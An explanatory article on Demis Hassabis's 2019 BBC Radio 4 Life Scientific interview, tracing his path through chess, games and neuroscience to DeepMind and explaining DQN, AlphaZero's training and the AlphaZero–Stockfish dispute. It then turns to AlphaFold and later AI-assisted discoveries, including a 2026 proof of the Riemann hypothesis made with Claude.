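# Demis Hassabis on BBC Radio 4's The Life Scientific (2019)

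## What was the programme, and what record of it is there?

*The Life Scientific* is a weekly interview programme on BBC Radio 4, the BBC's national speech station, in which the physicist Jim Al-Khalili talks to scientists about their lives and their research. His guest for the 200th episode, on Tuesday 5 November 2019, was Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google bought in 2014. The episode covered Hassabis's route to AI through chess, computer games and a doctorate in neuroscience, then his hopes for what AI would do for science.

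The broadcast details come from two sources. BBC Radio 4's *Demis Hassabis on artificial intelligence* (2019), a podcast listing that carries the BBC's own summary, gives the date, the episode number and the producer, Anna Buckley. Science Focus (2019), the BBC's science magazine, gives the same date and number, and its staff spoke to Al-Khalili just after he recorded the episode. The listed podcast runs for 33 minutes, slightly more than the half-hour Radio 4 allots the series, so podcast and broadcast may not match word for word. In March 2020 the BBC World Service, the corporation's international network, released a shorter edit, also as a podcast.

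### What text of the interview exists

Very little of the episode exists as text. There seems to be no full transcript, and no press report that quotes it. The recording is still on podcast platforms, so anyone can check a point by listening to it.

The main record is the programme description, a summary of just under 300 words that the BBC published with the episode. There is also a machine-made transcript of roughly the first two minutes of the World Service edit, which probably covers little more than the introductions.

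The description is a decent guide to the programme's themes and their order: chess, a first computer, Cambridge, the games industry, neuroscience, DeepMind, then the future of research. It records little of what anyone said. Only one sentence, about games being the ideal testing ground for AI, is attributed to Hassabis with "he says", and even its phrasing may be the BBC's. The description ends with the question of whether a human and an AI might share the next Nobel Prize, which could have come from Hassabis, Al-Khalili or whoever wrote the summary. It also mentions that many people fear AI, but does not include Hassabis's reply.

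The nearest thing to a full text of the programme is the transcript of a different conversation. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) confirms that the company released an extended interview between Hassabis and the mathematician Hannah Fry on 17 September 2019, seven weeks before the broadcast. The complete transcript, DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, covers much of the same ground, including junior chess, the search for investors and the risks of AI. It is good evidence of what he thought that autumn, but it cannot show what he told Al-Khalili.

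The September 2019 interview also has an obvious weakness, which is that DeepMind commissioned it. Fry asked some awkward questions, including whether the company needed the public's trust at all. But she closed the series by telling listeners that she would join Hassabis in his optimism, and an outside interviewer might have ended it differently.

### How the series works

Radio 4 launched *The Life Scientific* on 11 October 2011. Dacey (2011) pointed out that day, in *Discovering the human side of science*, that scientists were often on the radio, usually to explain the technicalities of a news story, but rarely got airtime to talk about themselves. Dacey likened the new format to *Desert Island Discs*, the long-running Radio 4 show in which celebrities discuss favourite songs and, through them, their lives. The first guest, the geneticist Paul Nurse, described learning in his fifties,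 through an application for an American Green Card, that the woman he had taken for his sister was his mother.

An episode normally starts with the guest's childhood and school and works towards their research. People who know the guest add their own insights, as Brent Wilson noted in his Geological Society review of a book Buckley drew from the series. The audience is large for a science programme, at more than two million listeners a week according to *Anna Buckley*, an author page on the site of the publisher Hachette, which is not a disinterested source.

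Five months before the Hassabis episode, Al-Khalili described his interviewing method to Times Higher Education (*Jim Al-Khalili*, 2019). He tries to ask what he thinks listeners would ask. He finds this easier with an entomologist or a psychologist than with a fellow physicist, when he has to keep the interview from becoming a technical chat between friends. He also tries to get past a guest's familiar story. Before his 2014 interview with Peter Higgs, after whom the Higgs boson is named, he wrote in *Peter Higgs* (2014) that he wanted more than the popular picture of a shy man embarrassed by his own fame. Higgs explained the theory clearly, and Al-Khalili then asked for an idiot's guide as well, to be safe.

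The best description of Al-Khalili's interviewing manner is a radio column in the *Spectator* from February 2019, *Tables turned* (Chisholm, 2019). Chisholm credited him with his own style of interviewing, which leads guests from biography to the intricacies of their work and puts them and the listeners at ease. She was reviewing an episode in which the broadcaster Adam Rutherford interviewed Al-Khalili before an audience at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The laughter and applause made her notice how private the programme normally feels. In the full review, which also ran in The Spectator Australia as *The man who never cried* (2019), she added that she had not learned how Al-Khalili developed his gift for communicating science, or why he moved into quantum biology. She thought perhaps only Al-Khalili could have drawn out the answers.

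A friendly half-hour interview is better suited to exploring a guest's motives and early influences than to pressing a hard question repeatedly. If it can miss the central questions about a physicist's career, it can certainly miss some about the head of a company. According to the BBC's one-sentence summary of *The Life Scientific*, Al-Khalili asks scientists what their discoveries "might do for us in the future", which is more likely to draw out hopes than doubts. This hardly matters with most guests, but Hassabis was describing a technology that his employer meant to profit from.

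Al-Khalili had already interviewed the AI researcher and philosopher Margaret Boden in 2014 and the roboticist Alan Winfield, on robot ethics, in 2017. He may well have pressed Hassabis harder than the format suggests, but the programme description does not show whether he did.

### What Al-Khalili thought about AI

Al-Khalili already had firm views on AI. In September 2018, as incoming president of the British Science Association, a charity that promotes public engagement with science, he told journalists that a couple of years earlier he would have picked climate change, or perhaps terrorism or pandemics, as the most pressing subject for public debate. He now picked the future of AI as "the most important conversation we should be having", because AI would dominate what happened with all the others, for better or worse. The report in Computing, *UK must avoid 'fear-driven backlash' in artificial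 intelligence*, ran under a line calling AI a greater threat than climate change, poverty or terrorism. That line overstates his view, because he was ranking subjects for public debate and allowed that AI's effect might be good.

Al-Khalili argued, roughly, that AI was changing faster than anyone was scrutinising it. If the public lost interest, politicians would treat it as a low priority, and regulation might come too late. People could then turn against AI, as many in Britain had turned against genetically modified food around the turn of the century. Laursen (2018), in *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*, quoted him as saying that, at the very least, the public sector would then fail to use the technology fully, and inequality might grow. He also wanted government money for skills and training to help workers through the disruption.

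The Jersey Evening Post reported that, at the same briefing, he also feared AI could end up uncontrolled in the hands of a few supremely powerful companies and wanted it added to the school curriculum. He compared making that change to shifting a giant tanker in mid-ocean.

In September 2018, Jim Al-Khalili was telling audiences not to be afraid of AI. His documentary *The Joy of AI* went out on BBC Four on 4 September, and the accompanying podcast, Science Focus' *Jim Al-Khalili*, was subtitled "Why AI is not the enemy". In Science Focus' *Exploring Artificial Intelligence with Jim Al-Khalili*, he argued that self-aware machines were many decades off, if they came at all, and that people in the field were confident they could build in safeguards. He said that steam engines and factory robots had also displaced workers, and new kinds of work had followed, but he granted that nobody yet knew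 how large the effect would be this time. He was more nervous that AI was "still very dumb" and that dumb but powerful people might control it. The following March, in a government blog post, *We're a global leader in AI, but we must listen to society's concerns* (2019), he rejected any attempt to slow the technology down and repeated that the worry should be the humans in control of it.

The warning and the reassurance are consistent if the danger lies in how people use AI. In that case, regulation and public debate are most of what is needed, and fear of the machines is a distraction. But Al-Khalili treated the possibility of systems escaping control mainly as a film plot about machines becoming conscious, and a system can pursue a badly specified goal without being conscious. Hassabis had been publicly more worried about this than Al-Khalili. In the September 2019 interview, he listed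 how to specify a system's goals and build in human values among the open technical questions.

Al-Khalili's fear about a few powerful companies applied directly to Hassabis. The programme description mentions that Google paid £400 million for DeepMind but doesn't cover regulation, jobs or corporate control. It does include fear of AI's "stupidity" alongside fear of its intelligence, which sounds a lot like Al-Khalili's remark from the year before, so he may have put some version of it to Hassabis.

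### DeepMind and its vocabulary in late 2019

According to the description, DeepMind's approach combined "deep learning" with "built-in rewards for making good decisions". Both phrases have fairly exact meanings.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. In a network meant to recognise dogs, a photograph goes in as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection strengths, adds them up and passes on a result. The final output is a single number representing the network's confidence that the picture shows a dog. When the answer is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts every strength in the direction that would have reduced the error. Deep learning means training networks that have many layers of these units. Al-Khalili told Science Focus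 that such a machine builds its own code as it learns, which is a fair image for a general audience but slightly inaccurate, because training changes the connection strengths and not the code.

The "built-in rewards" belong to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Suppose a program learning noughts and crosses keeps an estimate, for each opening square, of how often starting there leads to a win. The estimate for a corner begins at 0.5. The program opens in the corner and wins, earning a reward of 1, and the training rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward, to 0.55. The next time it opens there, it loses and gets a reward of 0, so the estimate drops a tenth of the way towards 0, to 0.495. Over thousands of games, the estimates come to hover near the real winning rates, and the program increasingly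 picks the squares with the highest estimates, even though no one has programmed in why a corner is good. Chess and Go have far too many positions to keep a separate number for each, so a neural network supplies the estimates instead.

DeepMind's long-term aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the September 2019 interview, Hassabis admitted that the term had no agreed definition, but said he and his co-founder Shane Legg used it to mean a system capable of a wide range of tasks. Human-level AGI would manage "pretty much" the full spectrum of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. He gave a stricter definition in a later interview, recorded at Davos and published by CMSWire, requiring "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all".

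By either standard DeepMind was a long way off in 2019, as Hassabis acknowledged. He told Fry that his group was probably the biggest of its kind in the world, but that its systems were "still quite nascent" and not yet general-purpose. He thought AI was nowhere near being able to converse naturally or learn abstract concepts. DeepMind was famous for its game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Google owned the company but did not merge it with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, until 2023, according to Azhar (2023) in *Azeem's Picks*.

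The programme aired in 2019, a year before AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and three years before ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a household subject. The BBC's summary opened with Hassabis's wish to create AI and use it to help humanity. When Radio 4 had him back for a long interview with Evan Davis in October 2023, the station's summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, listed Google's answer to ChatGPT and the potential extinction of the human race among the topics.

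## How did chess, games and neuroscience lead Hassabis to DeepMind?

Hassabis learned chess at four and was once ranked second in the world for his age as a child. According to BBC Radio 4's description of the programme, trying to work out how to win at chess got him thinking about thinking. He used his chess winnings to buy a Sinclair Spectrum, an early home computer, and taught himself to program it from books. He moved away from competitive chess after what he called an epiphany at a large tournament in Liechtenstein, when it struck him that all the brainpower there could be doing something more useful for humanity. He told that story on *Desert Island Discs* in 2017, and his old school, Queen Elizabeth's School, Barnet, summarised the interview in *Life is so rich*.

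Hassabis worked in games both before and after his degree, although the BBC's description puts Cambridge before the games industry. He took his A-levels at 16 and won a place at Cambridge, but he was too young to take it up. He went instead to Bullfrog Productions, a British games company, after winning a job there in a competition. He was also too young for Bullfrog to employ legally, so it paid him in cash. At 17 he was the lead programmer and co-designer of *Theme Park*, a game about running an amusement park that sold several million copies. Before he was 18, he turned down a seven-figure offer in order to study, according to the publisher's summary of Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). He graduated in computer science in 1997. He then founded a games company, Elixir Studios, and later took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, according to the Royal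 Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS*.

In DeepMind's September 2019 interview, he described all this as preparation. He said he had long wanted to build a company like DeepMind and had worked backwards to the skills he would need, though he admitted that it was "hard to say which way round it is". Elixir's history makes it harder to believe that he planned it all. Its first game, *Republic: The Revolution*, was meant to simulate an entire fictional country, but the finished version was much smaller and got lukewarm reviews. The studio closed in 2005, after a major project was cancelled, and Hassabis went back to university only after that. In June 2026 he told Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, that he had tried to reuse every experience towards one goal (transcript in McDowell, 2026), which seems closer to what happened.

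### The hippocampus study

Hassabis chose memory and imagination for his doctorate because AI could do neither. His supervisor, Eleanor Maguire, was a leading expert on the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for memory. While designing *Theme Park*, he had often pictured how a player would experience a change before anyone programmed it, and this felt a lot like remembering something vividly. He suspected that the brain used a kind of simulation engine for both remembering and imagining. If so, people who had lost their memories through damage to the hippocampus should also struggle to imagine things.

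In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues tested this on five men with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, and on ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. An interviewer read out a short cue, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and each man described the scene in as much detail as he could, without using a real memory. A card on the desk reminded him what to imagine. Of the ten scenes each man described, seven were set in places such as a pub or a museum, and three were events that might happen in his own future.

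The researchers scored each description from 0 to 60. The score combined the number of details, the participant's own ratings, a measure of whether the scene held together in space, and a scorer's judgement of its quality. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. For spatial coherence, the averages were 0.1 and 3.7, because the patients tended to report separate images while the healthy men saw a whole scene. Oddly, the patients felt just as present in their scenes as the healthy men did.

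To test whether the patients struggled only because they couldn't recall what a beach or a pub contains, the researchers gave one of them photographs, sounds and smells that suited each scene. He did no better, which is evidence against that explanation, though from only one patient.

The study has limits besides its size. The main scorer knew which participants were patients, although a second scorer who did not know rechecked two of the fifteen participants and broadly agreed. One of the five patients, known as P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy men did, despite severe amnesia. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that he had enough working tissue left to do so. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) reported that he had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, and they looked for similar cases to check whether he was an exception.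 A 2011 study, *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, added another patient who could imagine future scenarios. It also described a rival theory, in which people imagine the future by recombining details of their past. On that theory, the patients may have struggled because they had too few memories to recombine.

The title of the 2007 paper is also too strong. Mullally and Maguire (2014) found in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* that patients with this kind of damage were about as good as healthy people at working out how events might have gone differently. They seem to lack the ability to build a rich, coherent scene. In 2019 Hassabis put it more accurately, saying that you can't really imagine "vividly" without a hippocampus. The journal *Science* counted the 2007 research among its ten breakthroughs of that year.

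### Inspiration and validation

In DeepMind's September 2019 interview, Hassabis gave two uses for neuroscience in building AI. The first was inspiration, when the brain's way of doing something suggests a new algorithm. The second was validation. Engineers had developed reinforcement learning before neuroscientists found in the 1990s that the brain does a version of it. Hassabis reasoned that because the brain is the only general intelligence known to exist, reinforcement learning could plausibly be part of an artificial one, so it was worth persisting when an early version failed.

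Hassabis wanted to use the brain's algorithms and overall architecture, which he called a systems neuroscience approach, and he rejected copying the brain neuron by neuron. He expected the details to differ because silicon and living tissue have different strengths and weaknesses.

The validation argument is useful for deciding where to spend money, but it shows only that some form of reinforcement learning can work inside a general intelligence. The form DeepMind was building might still have been the wrong one. Inspiration is harder to assess, because nearly any algorithm resembles something in the brain if one describes both loosely enough. The case for it is fairly strong with DeepMind's Atari system, which stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them. Its designers compared this to the way the hippocampus replays recent experience. The case is weaker with AlphaZero.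 Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, a co-author of the hippocampus study, both worked on it, yet the 32 references in the first AlphaZero paper cover games, computing and chips, and include no neuroscience studies.

### Starting a company

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He told Fry in 2019 that he was a scientist first and an entrepreneur second, and would have stayed in academia if the work had been possible there. He thought universities were good at long-term questions but slow, and that it was hard to build momentum there. He wanted to combine their ambition with the pace of a start-up. He said a small academic laboratory would have struggled to provide the engineering that AlphaGo needed. He made a similar case in an October 2024 interview for the Nobel Prize's website. Asked whether it mattered that a private company did this research, he replied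 that it needed a lot of computers, so why not let the private sector pay? He had taken Bell Labs, the American telephone monopoly's research laboratory, as a model.

Investors were less keen, because the plan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, with no product in mind. European venture capitalists typically wanted ten times their money back within three to five years, when a research company has barely started. Hassabis needed investors who would wait ten or twenty years for a thousandfold return, and he thought the most likely candidates were self-made billionaires in Silicon Valley.

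One investor, whom Hassabis did not name to Fry, had been a strong junior chess player. The founders spent about a year preparing to meet him and got themselves invited to a conference he was sponsoring. At the party afterwards, hundreds of people wanted to pitch to him, but Hassabis talked to him about chess. He said the game was so good because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. The investor stopped to think, and invited the founders back the next day for a half-hour pitch.

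### Why start with games?

Hassabis explained his reasons for starting with games most fully to Levin in 2026. Games are self-contained and designed to challenge people. A system can play one repeatedly without hurting anyone, and much faster than a person could. Games also have a clear objective, which is very important for reinforcement learning because the score can serve as the reward. Researchers can start with very easy games and move on to harder ones. In 2019, Hassabis conceded that his background might have biased him towards games, but he still thought they were the logical place to start.

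DeepMind first worked on Atari games from the 1970s, starting with *Pong*, the simplest of them, in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. Hassabis told Levin that until then, researchers had used reinforcement learning mostly on toy problems such as small grids. DeepMind's system, the deep Q-network (DQN), received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, without being told where the ball was or that there was one.

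The system worked roughly as follows:

1. A neural network took in the pixels from the last few frames and gave a number for each possible movement of the bat. The number was an estimate of the points the system could expect to gain from then on if it made that movement.
2. The system usually made the movement with the highest number, but sometimes a random one, in case it turned out better.
3. It then had a new screen and perhaps a new point, and so a slightly better idea of how things were going. Training adjusted the network to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one.

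Suppose the estimate for moving the bat up is 0.2, and the system then wins a point. The estimate for moving up in that position rises. The next time the system reaches the position just before it, the estimate for the move that leads from one to the other rises too, because that move now leads to a position with a higher estimate. Over many games, credit for a point spreads back to the movements that set it up. Deep learning interpreted the pixels, and the system learned from the rewards how to respond to them.

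For months, the system moved the bat jerkily and lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. Hassabis first recalled this lasting six months, then said it might have been two. As the company spent its couple of million dollars, he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, possibly by luck, and later began winning games. By December 2013, DeepMind was reporting better-than-human scores on some Atari games.

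### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind the next month, for a reported £400 million. According to Queen Elizabeth's School, Barnet, Hassabis said on *Desert Island Discs* that most of his investors had not wanted to sell, but that he sold because Google could speed up the mission. The money let him hire more researchers. This is his own account of his motives, but what DeepMind did next fits it. DeepMind used more than 5,000 of Google's own specialised chips for the first AlphaZero paper, which hardly any university could have matched. The sale also made DeepMind's research depend on one very large company, which he rarely dwelt on when explaining his decision.

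### AlphaGo

Go was the obvious next target. Chess programs had long scored positions using rules that strong players helped to write, starting with the value of the pieces. In Go, every stone is worth the same, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no one managed to find successful rules of thumb. Hassabis and David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo project, had discussed the problem since they were students at Cambridge in the 1990s.

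AlphaGo's first neural network trained on records of human games, learning to predict the move an expert would make. It then played against versions of itself, with winning as the reward. A second network learned to estimate which player was likely to win from a given position. During a match, the first network suggested moves worth examining and the second evaluated the resulting positions, so the program could ignore nearly all possible continuations.

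In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee was a former world champion by then, though the BBC's description calls him the world Go champion. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game went against centuries of accepted practice. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's own account, quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program was a machine calculating probabilities, but that the move changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

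### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, trained without human games. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position as input and gives two outputs, both random at first: a probability for each legal move, *p*, and a prediction of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.

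Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that looked promising or that it had not yet explored much. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a second set of probabilities, *π*. The program chose its move using those, played both sides to the end and recorded the result, *z*. Training then adjusted the network's connection strengths, *θ*, to reduce this quantity:

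*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalizes bad predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.3 but 480 of the 800 simulations went to it, training pushes the 0.3 towards 0.6. The last term penalizes very large connection strengths. The next search starts from better guesses and so finds better moves, which the network then learns. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always as strong as it is.

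### Was it the best chess computer after four hours?

According to the programme description, AlphaZero became the best chess computer in the world after playing against itself "for just four hours". The figure comes from the 2017 preprint (a paper released before journal review). Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero at different stages of training against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in games at one second a move. AlphaZero pulled ahead after four hours of training. The version that played the full match had trained for nine hours, on 44 million games.

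Four hours is also only the elapsed time. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. Generating the same games on one of the 5,000 chips would have taken over two years. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess* (2017) that the four-hour figure was "highly misleading" for this reason.

AlphaZero won the 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Romstad thought the result meant little by itself. Each side had a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to save time for critical moments. The Stockfish version was a year old, ran on more processing threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that Stockfish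 played without its usual library of openings, and called the match "dishonest" in Klein's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* (2017). He didn't think a fairer match would have changed the winner, though. He also told Doggers that AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer. AlphaZero did use one for training, but it played the match on one machine with four chips.

DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later in the journal *Science*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports 1,000 games between the two programs, each with three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship.

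| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Time allowed | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB for stored positions | 44 processor cores |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero still won clearly, though its lead fell from about 100 points to about 50 by the usual chess rating formula. It also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening library, and it beat Stockfish even when AlphaZero had a tenth of the thinking time. But the chess news site chess24 noted that Stockfish 10 had just come out and might do better, and that the two programs' hardware was too different to compare directly.

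So the BBC's sentence is a fair simplification of a real result. After four hours of training on thousands of chips, AlphaZero was ahead of the leading conventional program at very fast chess. There is also good evidence that it was better at slow chess, but this comes from matches that DeepMind ran itself, using a version trained for nine hours.

### What games leave out

The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov was impressed by AlphaZero, and told Klein that a machine able to surpass centuries of human knowledge "in complex closed systems" would change the world. Most problems outside games are not closed. AlphaZero had the exact rules and could use them to simulate what would follow from any move, which nobody can do for an economy or a hospital ward. Chess players can also see the whole board and agree on who won, whereas outside games important facts are often hidden, mistakes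 may have serious consequences, and people can disagree about what counts as a good result.

AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the one that played chess couldn't play Go. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that systems which mastered a specific skill often failed when the task changed even slightly. Hassabis had noticed something similar as a student, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. He told McDowell's Stanford audience that Kasparov's brain had impressed him more than the computer, because Kasparov could compete with it on equal terms and also speak five languages and drive a car. AlphaZero's training method was far more general than Deep Blue's, but each trained copy could still play only one game.

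## What did he hope AI would do for science, and has it happened?

According to BBC Radio 4's description of the programme, Hassabis imagined people and computers working together to understand the world. His algorithms had already inspired Go and chess players to play better, and he hoped AI would do the same for scientific research. The closing question was whether a human and an AI might share the next Nobel Prize.

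The comparison with games is a little awkward. Strong players improve by studying how the programs play, but AlphaZero reached its level without using any human games and plays without human help. If science went the same way, people would learn a lot from AI but contribute less and less.

Whether an AI shares in a discovery depends on which parts of the work it does. It is a tool if people choose the question and the approach, and use it for a step that would otherwise be slow or impossible. It is a collaborator if it also supplies ideas that the work depends on. It is the discoverer if it does most of the thinking, perhaps including choosing the question, and people mainly check the result.

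Hassabis seems to have hoped that AI would make discoveries itself, rather than only serve as a tool. In DeepMind's September 2019 interview, he said he was waiting for an AI system to make a Nobel Prize-level discovery. He called that "a big watershed moment" because it would take some kind of true creativity.

### Problems that open up others

Hassabis told Fry that he kept a working list of a dozen or two scientific problems that would transform society if solved. He called them root-node problems, after the point in a tree diagram from which all the branches grow. When Fry asked for the list, he laughed and said he couldn't give it, but he did name cheap, abundant, clean energy as one item. It might come from fusion, or from much better solar panels and batteries.

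He gave water as an example of what cheap clean energy would make possible. Many poor communities lack clean water. Seawater is plentiful and desalination already works, but it uses so much energy that mainly rich countries can afford it. He said cheap clean energy would solve the problem "almost straight away". He hoped DeepMind would contribute a new material, such as one for a battery that was 50% more efficient, cost a tenth as much and lasted ten times as long.

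Suppose, using invented but realistic prices, that a plant needs 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make a cubic metre of fresh water, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and spends another 50 cents on equipment and staff. The water costs 85 cents. If electricity falls to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the water costs 53.5 cents, a saving of more than a third. But someone still has to pay for the plant, and a village far from the coast also needs a pipeline. Energy is therefore a real obstacle, but probably not the only one. Hassabis acknowledged that desalination technology might also need to improve.

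Energy was still a hope in early 2026. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika, a senior Google executive, interviewed Hassabis about the benefits he would most like to see from his work. Hassabis put health first, especially diseases that mostly affect poorer parts of the world, followed by energy, climate and the environment.

### Better behaviour or better technology

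In 2019 Hassabis thought climate change and inequality would get worse over the next few years. He believed society needed an exponential improvement either in human behaviour, meaning more cooperation and less selfishness, or in technology. He saw little evidence of better behaviour in the politics of the time, so he wanted to bet on technology, though he added that people should try both.

One objection is that technology does not determine who benefits. A much cheaper battery would help with climate change almost regardless of who owned the patent. It would reduce inequality only if poorer people got a good share of the gains, and the patent owner might keep most of them. Spreading a new technology also requires much of the cooperation that Hassabis thought was missing, because governments have to agree on what to build and who pays.

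Hassabis accepted at least part of this. He told Fry that society has to decide how the benefits "accrue to different people" and make sure the result is fair. He did not explain how society would do that when a few companies own the technology, and he talked mostly about educating and engaging the public.

DeepMind's later record is mixed. It made its protein predictions free, and by Hassabis's count more than three million researchers in 190 countries have used them. But he also co-founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery business, to build on that work. Language is also a barrier. In *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), a Royal Society discussion, the engineer Alison Noble said that people in India worry about models trained on Western data, which work less well in their languages.

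### AlphaFold and the 2024 Nobel Prize

The protein predictions came from AlphaFold 2, which is still the best example of what Hassabis hoped for in 2019. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can measure the shape in a laboratory, but this is slow and needs very expensive equipment. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, typically in seconds.

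An average protein could in principle fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, so no computer could try them all. As Hassabis and Manyika explain, AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 shapes that biologists had measured over several decades. The patterns in those shapes let it skip nearly all the possibilities, much as AlphaGo searched only plausible moves.

The main test came in 2020 at CASP14, the fourteenth round of a competition in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. To calculate the main score, the assessors lay each prediction over the measured shape and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place. They repeat this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four percentages. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest group of proteins. The organisers informally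 regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement.

This result was remarkable but limited. AlphaFold 2 predicts a single still structure, whereas real proteins change shape, and some parts have no stable shape at all. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts how pairs of molecules fit together, but a living cell involves long cascades of interactions among many more. A protein's shape also doesn't show whether a drug aimed at it will be safe. Isomorphic Labs is developing about half a dozen further systems to predict toxicity and other properties of possible drugs.

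The same method also won't work everywhere. Hassabis looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Predicting protein shapes met these criteria, though he described the 150,000 known shapes as only just enough data. Many of the problems he most wants to solve are harder to set up this way. For example, nobody has a simulator of a whole human body that could replace a drug trial.

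AlphaFold was clearly a tool, since biologists had posed the problem fifty years earlier and gathered the data, and people at DeepMind designed the system. Paul Nurse, the geneticist who had been the first guest on *The Life Scientific*, said at the Royal Society that AlphaFold had been amazing because it let his laboratory test hypotheses quickly. He was less impressed by language models. He found their surveys of the scientific literature useful for getting started but boring.

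David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold 2. So a human and an AI have not literally shared a Nobel Prize. We can infer fairly little about AI from this, because the committees have only ever given the science prizes to people and would have to change that practice before a program could win one.

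In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, published that October, Hassabis said the Nobel Prize was "maybe" a watershed because AI was now advanced enough to help with scientific discovery. In 2019 he had reserved the word "watershed" for an AI that made the discovery itself. He also told the Nobel Prize's website that these systems were tools, and that a human scientist had to come up with the right question or hypothesis.

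### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A much better candidate for a shared discovery came from a rival company in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which is about as small as mathematicians could hope for.

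Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quoted Alpöge's letter about who did what. Alpöge had noticed that two different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The proof is based on Stepanov's argument, which proves a related version of the hypothesis. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an equation has the same solution, and it is hard to find a counterpart for this among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of constructions called theta lifts to imitate it. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that by the end Claude had "far outpaced" him.

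This fits the collaborator reading best, though Claude came close to being the discoverer in the last stages. A person chose the problem and found the starting point, and the AI supplied ideas that the proof depends on. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) similarly reported that people still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies for the month's other results. Some of those results came from a 16-year-old running her own AI system on a laptop.

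The account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. That gives him some reason to praise it, but as a mathematician he also had a strong reason to keep the credit for the most famous problem in his field, and he gave much of it away. The proof doesn't depend on his word, because he released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community verified it.

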